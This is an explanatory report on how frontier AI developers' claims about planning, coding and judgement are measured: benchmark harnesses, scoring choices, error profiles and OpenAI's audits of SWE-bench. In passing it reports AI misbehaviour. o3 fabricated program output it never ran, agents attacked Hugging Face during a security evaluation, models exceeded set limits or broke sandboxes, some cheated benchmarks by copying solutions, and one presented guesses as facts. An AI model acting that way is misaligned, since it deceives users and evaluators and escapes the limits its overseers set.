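# Capability claims and error profiles of frontier AI models in planning, coding and judgement

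## Release claims, error profiles and the terms used to describe them

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A few companies, including OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), build frontier models and release new ones quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Each release comes with claims that the new model can do more than the last one and makes fewer errors. Many of these claims concern planning, coding and judgement, the abilities that determine whether someone can leave a model to work unsupervised for a while.

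For that purpose, the remaining errors matter as much as the average score. A reader can catch a chatbot's citation of a nonexistent book by looking it up, but if a valuation spreadsheet has a sound layout and working formulas, figures from the wrong year may well reach the person who acts on it. Some practitioners think that errors are moving from plain invention towards mistakes that look right. Testing that idea requires terms for describing errors and some knowledge of where the claims come from.

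### What comes with a release

The release post is the developer's public announcement of a model. Anthropic's post for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, is typical. It contains a table of scores against the previous model and its competitors, quotes from early testers, prices, and a reference to a longer document for the details. Posts often include demonstrations as well. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* recounts one for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. Anthropic described the model coordinating more than 1,000 subagents (helper instances that each take part of the job) for eight days and producing an operating system that boots on a laptop. A demonstration like this shows that a model can produce such a result, but not how often it does.

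The longer document is the system card, which contains the developer's capability and safety tests. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers the company's pre-deployment evaluations area by area. Developers revise system cards after publishing them. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The card had described a change to the grading of one benchmark, but the company had run the published tests before making that change.

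Artificial Analysis, an outside testing firm, scored Fable 5.2 at 65 on its Intelligence Index, GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra leads Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. Both results can be correct because the tests use different tasks.

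Independent test scores can also depend on how the tester counts refusals. When Anthropic first released Fable 5, its safeguards refused some prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports two scores from the tester Vals AI on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

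### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* names the parts. A task is one test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a trial is one attempt at it. The transcript is the complete record of a trial, and the outcome is the state of the world when the trial ends. The two can differ, as an agent (a model that uses tools over many steps) may end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked" while the airline's database holds no reservation.

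A model's results vary from run to run, so readers need to know how the tester combined the attempts to interpret a score. Suppose a model succeeds on a task with probability p and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in k attempts, pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all k succeed, pass^k, is p^k. With p = 0.75 and three attempts, pass@k is about 98% and pass^k is about 42%. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports a pass^5 score: by OpenAI's account, Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a financial-analysis benchmark correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, that would correspond to roughly 91% on a single attempt.

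The harness is the software around a model in a test: its tools, memory handling, prompts and limits. A score always reflects both the model and the harness. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a newer model that seemed to have improved at a database task. The model tended to add LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows a query returns, and this happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Once an Anthropic engineer fixed the harness, much of the gain disappeared.

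An effort setting controls how much computation a model spends on a task. Opus 4.8 runs at "high" by default, and users can raise it to "extra" or "max". The setting can matter as much as the choice of model. ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* notes that in November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores on a coding benchmark with 76% fewer output tokens, the units of text a model generates.

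Testers can score a program with hidden tests, which are automatic checks that the model cannot see while it works. These are easy to run and repeat, but they cover only what their writer thought of. For open-ended work, testers write a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring the answer. A person or a model grader (an AI model that scores another model's output) then applies it. Anthropic advises teams to calibrate model graders against human experts, and warns that vague rubrics produce inconsistent judgements.

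### What counts as success

Planning is choosing and ordering steps that reach a goal under constraints. A plan succeeds if it produces the outcome the user asked for without breaking any constraint. It can be hard to decide what the constraints were. For example, on a flight-booking problem in a customer-service benchmark, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen. Anthropic reports that this counted as a failure.

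Coding means producing software that works and that people can maintain. Benchmarks mostly measure whether it works. SWE-bench Verified, long the standard benchmark, uses real problem reports from open-source projects. A solution passes if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others, even if it uses a thousand lines where a hundred would do.

Judgement is the ability to decide well when there is no answer key, including about what the user wants and what matters most. Developers readily claim that their models have it. Anthropic's testers found Opus 4.8 "sharper in its judgment", and OpenAI told users of GPT-6 Astra that they could delegate tasks with more confidence in the model's judgement. Judgement is also the ability least suited to benchmarks. By the standard in Anthropic's guide, a good task is one on which two experts would independently reach the same pass-or-fail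 verdict, but experts would disagree on much of what people call judgement.

The table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives two scores for one knowledge-work benchmark, and they rank the models differently. Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 on the rubric, by 66.1% to 61.2%, but Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead on Elo, a rating computed from head-to-head comparisons, at 1800 to 1785. The two methods measure somewhat different things, and the table doesn't show which is closer to good judgement.

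### Error profiles and four kinds of error

An error profile describes a model's errors by kind, frequency, severity and ease of detection. Two models with the same score can have very different profiles, and a buyer may reasonably prefer the one whose mistakes are easier to catch.

Fabrication means presenting an invented fact, source, result or action as real. In April 2025 the research group Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code. *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a transcript from the test. A user asked for a random prime number, and o3 gave a number divisible by 3. When questioned, it produced what it said was the output of a program confirming that the number was prime, but it had not run any program.

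A flaw in otherwise competent work is a different kind of error. For example, login code might accept the right password, reject a wrong one, and let in anybody who leaves the field empty. Everything in the code is real and most of it is correct, but a reviewer who tests only one right password and one wrong one will miss the flaw.

A model can misunderstand a task and still do the work without a mistake. For example, a manager at a company whose financial year starts in February might ask for last quarter's sales, and the model might correctly add up sales for the calendar quarter without asking which quarter the manager meant. Sometimes the person who set the task is partly to blame. An audit of Terminal-Bench, another coding benchmark, found tasks whose instructions didn't specify where to save a script, although the tests required it to be in a particular place.

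Misplaced confidence is the gap between how sure a model sounds and how often it is right. A good match between the two is called calibration. In May 2026 Willison (2026) quoted a complaint that when people have an AI model rewrite their bug reports before submitting them, the conclusions are "more often than not inaccurate but always full of confidence". A tentative guess about the cause of a bug would have helped whoever had to fix it, but presenting the same guess as a finding sends that person to the wrong file.

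These kinds of error overlap in practice. The o3 transcript contains a wrong answer, an invented program run and a good deal of unjustified certainty, and an evaluator has to decide whether to count one error or three.

Ease of detection needs terms of its own. A subtle error is a mistake in work that looks competent and passes a quick or standard check. An unflagged flaw is a defect that the model's own report of the work does not mention, whether or not a reviewer would notice it. The detection rate is the share of errors that a given reviewer or check finds, and the undetected error rate is the share of all outputs that contain an error the review missed. If each faulty output contains one error, then

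undetected error rate = error rate × (1 − detection rate).

In a hypothetical case, an older model errs in 20% of its outputs and a reviewer catches 90% of the errors, so 2% of all outputs pass review with a mistake. A newer model errs in only 10%, but its errors are harder to see and the reviewer catches 70% of them, so 3% pass with a mistake. The developer can truthfully announce that the newer model makes half as many errors, even though the customer ends up with more undetected ones.

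### The hypothesis of a shift

The best-known statement that errors have become subtler comes from Andrej Karpathy, a former researcher at OpenAI and Tesla. In October 2025 he said that AI agents "just don't work". By December he was leaving about 80% of his coding to them, and in January 2026 he published notes on the experience, summarised in The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He wrote that the mistakes were no longer simple syntax errors but "subtle conceptual errors" like those of a hasty junior developer. By his account, models make wrong assumptions and build on them without checking, do not ask for clarification or point out inconsistencies, and write bloated code. In *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, addyo writes more generally that the problems "didn't disappear, they shifted", but the essay relies on Karpathy's list and so adds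 little independent evidence.

In the Opus 4.8 post, Anthropic described a related fault in AI models generally: they sometimes jump to conclusions and confidently claim progress on thin evidence. The remark makes no comparison with earlier years. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the system card that Anthropic published in June, describes similar faults, drawing on the company's review of 886 internal sessions with Mythos 5, its strongest model at the time. The model skipped verification steps that required almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

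Developers' claims have changed over the same period. Early in 2025 OpenAI reported that testers had seen 39% fewer major errors from o3-mini than from o1-mini on difficult real-world questions. In April OpenAI (2025) announced that o3 made "20 percent fewer major errors" than o1 on difficult real-world tasks, in evaluations by external experts. The announcement gives no base rate and does not define "major", so the fall could be from 50% to 40% or from 5% to 4%. By 2026 developers were also making claims about how models handle their mistakes. Anthropic described Opus 4.8 as around four times less likely than its predecessor to let flaws in its own code pass unremarked, and it credits Fable 5.2 with "flagging results that don't reproduce". In the GPT-6 Astra post, OpenAI quotes a legal-software company that praises the model because it "surfaces unsupported assumptions". These newer claims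 appear alongside the benchmark tables and have not replaced them. They also describe something other than the error rate, since a model could flag twice as many flaws and still make as many as before.

None of this shows that the errors have changed. Karpathy's account is one programmer's impression, formed while he was handing over far more of his work than before, so he would have seen new kinds of mistake even if the model had stayed the same. The evidence has at least two other interpretations.

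One is that fabrication persists and people have stopped remarking on it. It has not declined steadily as models have become more capable. Axios' *Advanced AI gets more unpredictable* reported that although o3 made fewer major errors, it hallucinated, or made up answers, at more than twice o1's rate on one of OpenAI's own tests. In November 2026 a legal benchmark in OpenAI's release post still gave zero on its main measure to any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation. Plain blunders persist too. Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, writes that agents do things that would get a human fired on the spot.

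The other reading is that easy errors still happen but people no longer see them. Coding agents now run their own programs and fix what fails, so they can fix a syntax error before anyone sees it. Benchmarks also filter out easy errors. Anthropic recommends that tasks models nearly always pass should "graduate" from capability tests to a separate suite that checks for regressions. The announcement of Opus 4.5 in November 2025 led with its score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified. A year later, the benchmark table for Fable 5.2 leaves that test out and opens with FrontierCode 2.0, where the best score is 49.1%. Anyone who studies failures on the current tests will find difficult, interesting ones, because developers chose tests that produce them.

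An evaluator would tell these readings apart by running older and newer models on the same mix of tasks, including easy ones, and counting each kind of error before and after the agent's own repairs. If fabrication persists, its rate will stay about as high in the newer models. If the shift is a selection effect, most of it should disappear once easy tasks and unrepaired drafts are counted. The weak form of the hypothesis is that subtle errors make up a larger share of the total only because obvious errors have declined, which is good news. The strong form is that the rate of undetected errors has stayed the same or risen while headline scores improved.

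## How to read a release announcement

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and only vetted organisations can use it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, eight days later.

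Google's Gemini 4 family came out in the same season, but its release dates are harder to establish. Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects developers' posts, lists a Google post about Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon under 3 December. That is the day Releasebot first detected the post, which may be later than the release. Carbon was probably available by 9 November, because The Geek's *Anthropic выпустила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic had already compared Fable 5.2 with it. Neon was out by 26 November, when Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) published a ranking that included it, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*.

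### What the developers claimed

Claims about planning mostly concern long jobs that a model finished. Anthropic's main example is a demonstration in which Fable 5.2 and its subagents built an operating system. OpenAI reported a 5.5-point lead for Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a public benchmark, at about 5% of Fable 5.2's cost. Google promoted Gemini 4 with a post showing what 14 outside builders made with the models, including a glowing 3D Earth, physics simulations and small playable games.

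Anthropic supported its coding claims with a benchmark result and a practical example. Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a test by the coding company Cognition, against 45.5% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic also said the model helped move a critical service from Python to Rust, after which the service started about 26 times faster. OpenAI said that Astra "writes cleaner code". As support, Mynavi News mentions feedback from early users, who reported tidier code and fewer rounds of correction. Google again used the builders' projects as evidence.

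Judgement claims rely more on quotes, at least in Anthropic's case. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* takes its headline from an engineer at Shopify, who calls Fable 5.2's answers "really well considered" and trusts it to finish a job "with little intervention". This is one satisfied customer, and developers choose which customers to quote. Users' opinions may also reflect something other than ability. Kan and colleagues think opinions on social media mostly reflect how pleasant a model is to work with. They rank Astra first even though they find OpenAI's newest models extremely unpleasant.

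OpenAI supports some of its judgement claims with tests. For GPT-6 Astra, it built one around the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company during a security evaluation. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures whether it stays within the limits set for it. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without safeguards, exceeded them in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is useful evidence about one part of judgement, whether a model stops when it should. But OpenAI designed the test after it knew what had gone wrong, so a good result is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in situations nobody has foreseen.

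The system card for the Anthropic models is less flattering than the Shopify quote. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes its description of an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on biology research problems. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing literature of only shallow relevance and overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. The two accounts may both be accurate, since refining a loose idea for a software product is a different task from judging whether a line of research is new. The system card is more useful than the testimonials for learning where a model's judgement fails.

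### Seven questions to ask of a score

A reader can check most published scores by asking, in order, who ran the test, which model version, harness and effort setting they used, how many attempts the model got, which rivals the developer compared it with, and which previously reported benchmarks are missing from the table.

The organisation that wrote a test is often not the one that ran it. Cognition wrote FrontierCode 2.0, but Fable's score of 49.1% comes from Anthropic's own testing. OpenAI wrote and ran GDPval v2, an internal test of long professional projects, and reports that Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor. With an internal test, outsiders have to trust the developer's choice of tasks as well as its scoring.

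The version matters because the model with the best score may not be the one a customer gets. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 sends blocked biology requests to Opus 5 and, like Fable 5, sends blocked cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. A security score for Mythos 5.2 is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary Fable customer will see on security tasks. Outside testers can also receive a different version. According to thezvi, METR, which evaluates frontier models, tested an early version of the underlying model that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

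These fallback models complicate OpenAI's main comparison. IBTimes UK notes that Astra's score on Agents' Last Exam covers all 122 tasks, while Fable's covers 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks where a fallback model had stepped in. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* gives GPT-6 Astra 59.3% on the test. If OpenAI measured its gains from that figure, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 64.5% and Fable 5.2 about 59.0%. Counting the nine missing tasks as complete failures would lower Fable to 54.6%, and counting them as perfect would raise it to 62.0%, so Astra would lead by 2.5 to 9.9 points.

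The harness can affect a score more than a new model does. In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark of unfamiliar problems, with a score of 99.9%. On the same day, ARC Prize also reported a score of 62.7% for the same model.

Willison explains that the 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard harness and the 99.9% from a "provider adapter" harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can go on using earlier work. Suppose the model discovers on its tenth move that touching a red tile resets the puzzle. Without its earlier reasoning, it may have to discover this again. The run with the adapter also cost less, $19,000 against $26,000, as one would expect if the model repeated less work.

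Both scores are valid, but the standard harness is better for comparing developers because every model runs with the same software. The adapter score shows what Astra can do with context handling designed for it, and a company whose own software discards the reasoning between requests shouldn't expect 99.9%. The choice of harness can also reverse a ranking. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* lists Fable 5.2 at 79% on the standard harness, far above GPT-6 Astra, but at 97.7% with the provider harness, slightly below it. thezvi and Engadget give Astra's higher score as 98.6% rather than 99.9%, but the order is the same with either figure.

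Effort settings are another reason to be careful when comparing scores. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, Fable 5.2 scores 65 at max effort and 62 at high. Astra scores 62 at its highest setting, so Fable leads by three points at max effort but only ties with Astra at high.

Effort settings also explain much of what developers say about cost. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same standard prices, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If Astra did the work for 5% of the cost, it must have done so mainly by using fewer tokens, and perhaps also through discounts on cached input. OpenAI ran Astra at its "xhigh" setting and compared it with Fable at max, which gave Fable its best chance of a high score but probably also its highest cost. The saving also varies by test. OpenAI puts Astra's cost at less than a third of its predecessor's on Agents' Last Exam,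 but on the Artificial Analysis index Astra's cost per task was 64% of its predecessor's ($4.00, down from $6.24).

Allowing several attempts can make a fairly reliable model look almost perfect. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). By the pass@k formula, a model that succeeded on 70% of single attempts would reach that score if every problem were equally hard. Partial credit can also raise a score. On OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, Fable 5.2 gets 89% with partial credit and 55% under strict scoring. OpenAI's 5.5-point lead on Agents' Last Exam is a partial-credit result, so it doesn't show how many more assignments Astra would complete.

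The choice of comparison model affects how large an improvement looks. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra set a new high on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a test of scientific work at the command line, and beat GPT-6 Astra by 9 points. thezvi lists GPT-6 Astra at 68% and Fable 5.2 at 74.6%. If OpenAI started from the same 68%, its new model leads Fable by only two or three points. OpenAI also says that Sol comes within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0. A buyer learns from this that the cheaper model scores nearly as well as the expensive one, but not how either compares with Fable. Comparison models also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's November comparison gave GPT-6 Astra 42.8% on FrontierCode 2.0, and OpenAI replaced the model the following week.

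Finally, the reader should compare the table with the previous model's table and with the system card. According to thezvi, Anthropic tested Fable 5.2 on many benchmarks that it left out of its main charts. On one of them, ProgramBench, the new model scored 85.6%, below Fable 5.1 at 87.6% and Opus 5.5 at 91.2%. Scores also fell by two points on HealthBench and four on PhysicianBench, both medical tests, though Anthropic attributed the larger fall to noise. But the charts also omitted some big gains, such as a rise from 72.3% to 82.1% on WANDR, so it would be unfair to conclude that Anthropic simply hid the bad news. The reader can usually tell from the missing number whether a benchmark was dropped because models had reached its ceiling, because someone found faults in it or because the new model did worse.

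### Points, percentages and misses

Even when two models have taken the same test under the same conditions, a developer can describe the gap between them in several ways. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark measures how many of 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities a model can find again. (CVE is the public catalogue of such flaws.) Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and that Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3%. All of these descriptions are correct:

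- Mythos scored 8.3 percentage points higher (89.6 − 81.3).
- Mythos found 10.2% more vulnerabilities (8.3 ÷ 81.3).
- Mythos missed 44% fewer vulnerabilities (8.3 ÷ 18.7, since Opus missed 18.7% and Mythos 10.4%).

Mythos found roughly 1,639 vulnerabilities and Opus 1,487, which left 190 and 342 undiscovered. The 10.2% increase in vulnerabilities found is relevant to a team that wants to know how much more a scan will turn up. If the team is worried about what an attacker could still find, the 44% reduction in vulnerabilities missed is more relevant, and is best read alongside the counts.

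Relative figures need more care when the starting point is low. OpenAI says Astra more than doubled Fable 5.2's pass rate on Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a legal benchmark. On the similarly named Legal Agent Benchmark, thezvi reports 7.2% for Fable and 8.6% for GPT-6 Astra. If pass rates on the Harvey test are similarly low, a model could double its rival's rate and still fail most of the assignments.

Claims can also change as the press repeats them. Help Net Security writes that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Mint writes that the model had 55% fewer "unneeded" blocks. Mint's wording would mean that the safeguards made fewer mistakes, which a fall in total blocks doesn't establish.

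The arithmetic doesn't show whether the benchmark measures the right thing. According to thezvi, the lead on CVE Rediscovery shrinks if the test limits how many reports a model may submit. Some of the lead may come from submitting more reports. The rediscovery rate counts only the real vulnerabilities in those reports, not the false alarms, which a security team would have to check one by one. Mediasat also reports that, according to a footnote to the announcement, the capability is roughly on par with Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's other evaluations.

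A customer's quote suggests a much bigger improvement than CVE Rediscovery, where Mythos 5.2 found only 14.4% more than Mythos 5.1. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said that the new model roughly doubled the "vulnerability discovery metrics" of Mythos 5.1. Mozilla was looking for new bugs in code that earlier Claude models had already searched, a task closer to what a customer would want. But the quote gives no counts, so the doubling could be from 5 bugs to 10 or from 500 to 1,000.

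### What a demonstration can show

One Anthropic engineer gave Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked it for a prototype operating system. The model's subagents wrote, tested and reviewed the code. The system has its own kernel (the core that controls the hardware), file storage, windows, a login screen, an installer, and drivers for the disk, keyboard and network.

This is real evidence about planning and coding, because the parts of an operating system depend on one another and it would not boot if they did not fit together. Anyone who believed that a model could not coordinate a project of this size at all should change their mind. But a single success, even at the first attempt, is compatible with a true success rate of only 5% at the usual 95% confidence level.

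To judge how far the result would carry over to other projects, readers need to know how much a human helped, how many attempts failed and how good the code is. Mediasat and TechRadar describe the engineer's initial request but not how often he stepped in afterwards. They don't mention abandoned runs, an outside review of the code or the cost. Anthropic may have disclosed more than these articles report, but from the articles alone it is hard to say whether another engineer could repeat the result or afford to try. If 1,000 subagents had worked nonstop for all eight days, they would have put in 192,000 hours, or about 22 years. The true figure may be far lower, depending on how many ran at once.

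Booting is also a weak test of quality. A system can boot and still lose files in a power cut or let someone log in without a password. A demonstration is unlikely to reveal such faults, because the presenter has no reason to cut the power or try an empty password.

Some demonstrations in the same release have stronger checks. A team of 1,000 Fable agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. This took 30 hours, compared with 11 days for an earlier research version of Claude. But on a benchmark based on the same job, thezvi reports that Fable 5.2 reached only 35% with the largest team size, up from 21%. The benchmark measures how far the model gets within fixed limits, rather than what is possible with enough agents. Another demonstration includes failures as well as successes. Mythos 5.2 developed a method for predicting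 the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and in testing the method accurately modelled 28 of 34 shells. Readers can't calculate a similar success rate for Google's collection of 14 projects, because they can't tell how many projects Google chose from.

### How outside testers rank the same models

Outside testers have less reason than developers to favour a particular model, but two of them disagree about which is best. Artificial Analysis puts Fable 5.2 first, with GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon close behind. SemiAnalysis, the research firm and newsletter where Kan and colleagues publish, puts Astra first on its GDPx benchmark with 19.3%, followed by Fable with 16.4%. Carbon is fifth with 10.9% and Neon sixth with 10.1%.

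The methods account for some of the disagreement. The Artificial Analysis index combines results into one general score, and its ranking here uses each model's highest effort setting. SemiAnalysis made the 206 GDPx tasks with 14 data companies. They cover 11 fields where SemiAnalysis expects frontier models to be most valuable, including chip design, law, quantitative trading and software engineering. SemiAnalysis deliberately left out other fields, such as government and real estate. The tasks are so hard that the best model on the benchmark's release day, Opus 5.5, scored just 12%. Carbon could plausibly come close to the leaders on a broad mix of work but fall well behind on tasks like these.

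Kan and colleagues say that safety classifiers, the filters that block risky requests, lower the overall GDPx scores of both Fable and Astra, so they publish a second leaderboard that leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment and gives partial credit for the remaining tasks. They accept that one can argue for either version. The main leaderboard, which counts refusals, is better for a biology laboratory, because a model that refuses its requests is of no use to it, while the second is better for someone interested in what the model could do without the filters. In any case, Astra's lead on the main leaderboard is small. It would be about six tasks out of 206 if every task counted equally, and a slightly different selection of tasks could reverse the order.

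Testers have their own interests. Three of the tests in OpenAI's launch claims or the coverage of them come from Artificial Analysis or carry its initials: AA-AnalystAgent, Harvey LAB-AA and AA-3D, in which people vote on 3D scenes. The firm gains attention when developers use its tests to promote their models. SemiAnalysis published its rankings in a post for paying subscribers that also advertised jobs on GDPx, so it has a reason to stress how difficult and distinctive its benchmark is. These interests could affect which tasks a tester chooses and which results it emphasises, though neither obviously favours OpenAI or Anthropic.

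Both rankings place Fable and Astra above Carbon, and buyers can give that some weight. The order of the top two is much less certain, and for many buyers it is the wrong basis for a choice. Kan and colleagues rank Astra first overall, but their subtitle calls it bad at software engineering, where OpenAI had promised cleaner code. A company choosing a coding model should look at the software engineering results before either overall score.

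## How to test a claim about coding

Most published coding scores come from repository benchmarks, in which a model has to fix a bug or add a feature in a real software project. This is closer to a programmer's job than solving a short puzzle. But automated tests usually determine the score, and code can pass them without being good enough for the project's maintainers to accept.

### From an issue to a score

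A repository holds a project's code and its history. On GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, a user reports a bug or requests a feature by opening an issue. A programmer with a solution submits it as a pull request. The project's maintainers review the change and either merge it into the main code or ask for revisions.

SWE-bench, published in 2023, turns this record into a test. Its problems come from issues that people had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure:

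1. The tester checks out the codebase, which means restoring it to its state just before the human fix.
2. The model receives this old code and the text of the issue, but not the tests.
3. The model edits the code. The resulting set of changes is its patch.
4. The tester applies the patch and runs two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The other set passes on the old code and should still pass, which shows that the patch hasn't broken anything else.
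5. The model solves the problem only if every test passes.

One problem comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. According to the issue, a function for solving equations of the form xⁿ = a (mod p) misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The model has to find the function and add the missing solution without breaking the rest of the library.

### How the tests mislead

The original pull request for the SymPy problem resolved three issues, and its tests cover all three, but the model is given only one of them. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that issue and then failed the tests for the other two.

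Tests can also require a detail that doesn't matter. In a problem from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The human programmer happened to choose that name, and the issue doesn't mention it. A model that solves the problem with a function called `read_hint` fails with an import error before the tests check what its code does.

Other tests are too lenient. Suppose resolving an issue requires a shop's software to apply a discount to web and phone orders, but the hidden tests cover only web orders. A patch that leaves out the discount on phone orders would still pass.

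Overly strict tests lower scores and lenient ones raise them, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out. They can also change how models rank. A model trained on the human fix may write `get_annotation`, as the tests require, and so score higher than an equally able model that wasn't trained on it.

### Two audits by OpenAI

OpenAI knew that the original SWE-bench had such faults. In 2024 it had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that only 5% to 10% of these were flawed. But in the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems caused the remaining failures.

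OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found. It concluded that 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious faults. The tests demanded a particular implementation in 35.5% of the 138 and checked for things that the description left out in 18.8%. The other 5.1% had different faults.

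The 59.4% refers to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, though people sometimes quote it as if it applied to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and OpenAI deliberately chose problems that were likely to have faults. This selection also made the audit bad at finding lenient tests, because if an incomplete patch passes, o3 appears to have solved the problem, and the problem is unlikely to be among the 138.

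If no model could solve the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%, so a model at 80.9% could gain only about three more points. But some models solved such problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. When OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about the benchmark, all three reproduced details of some problems or their solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

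Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the newer benchmark was designed to prevent both flaws. Its public problems come from projects whose licences make it less likely that developers trained models on them, and human experts added a list of requirements to each problem. The best models solved about 23% at first. Eight months later, the top score on the 731 public problems was 80.3%, and OpenAI carried out another audit.

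This time, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 problems as possibly broken. Researchers working with AI agents then reviewed the flagged problems and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five per problem, also reviewed them and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarised the result as about 30% broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

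This figure is a share of the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4%. It could be too low, because neither group looked for faults among the 445 problems that the filter passed. Lenient tests were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review.

The top score is surprisingly high for a benchmark with so many broken problems. A score of 80.3% means the model solved about 587 problems, but only 482 to 531 remained after OpenAI set aside the broken ones. The model must have passed at least 56 broken problems, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Lenient tests could explain many of these passes, and lucky guesses or memory could explain others. The Decoder also reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' histories.

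OpenAI has a stake in these tests, since a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.5, held the SWE-bench Verified record of 80.9% when OpenAI abandoned that benchmark. But an outsider who checked all of SWE-Bench Pro reached a similar conclusion. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an article on the forum LessWrong, estimates that 15% to 24% of the problems are unsolvable. OpenAI's two counts are roughly 23% and 25% after excluding problems whose main fault was lenient tests, since a model can still solve those.

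### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

Even good tests check only how a program behaves. A maintainer also has to read the code, change it later and explain it to new contributors.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared whether code passed tests with whether it was ready to merge, using 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human programmers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its patches and found none that a maintainer could merge without further work. Four of the 15 had passed the programmers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing faults, and one got the core function wrong. The researchers estimated that these four needed 26 minutes of repairs on average, about a third of the time a human had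 needed for a typical task.

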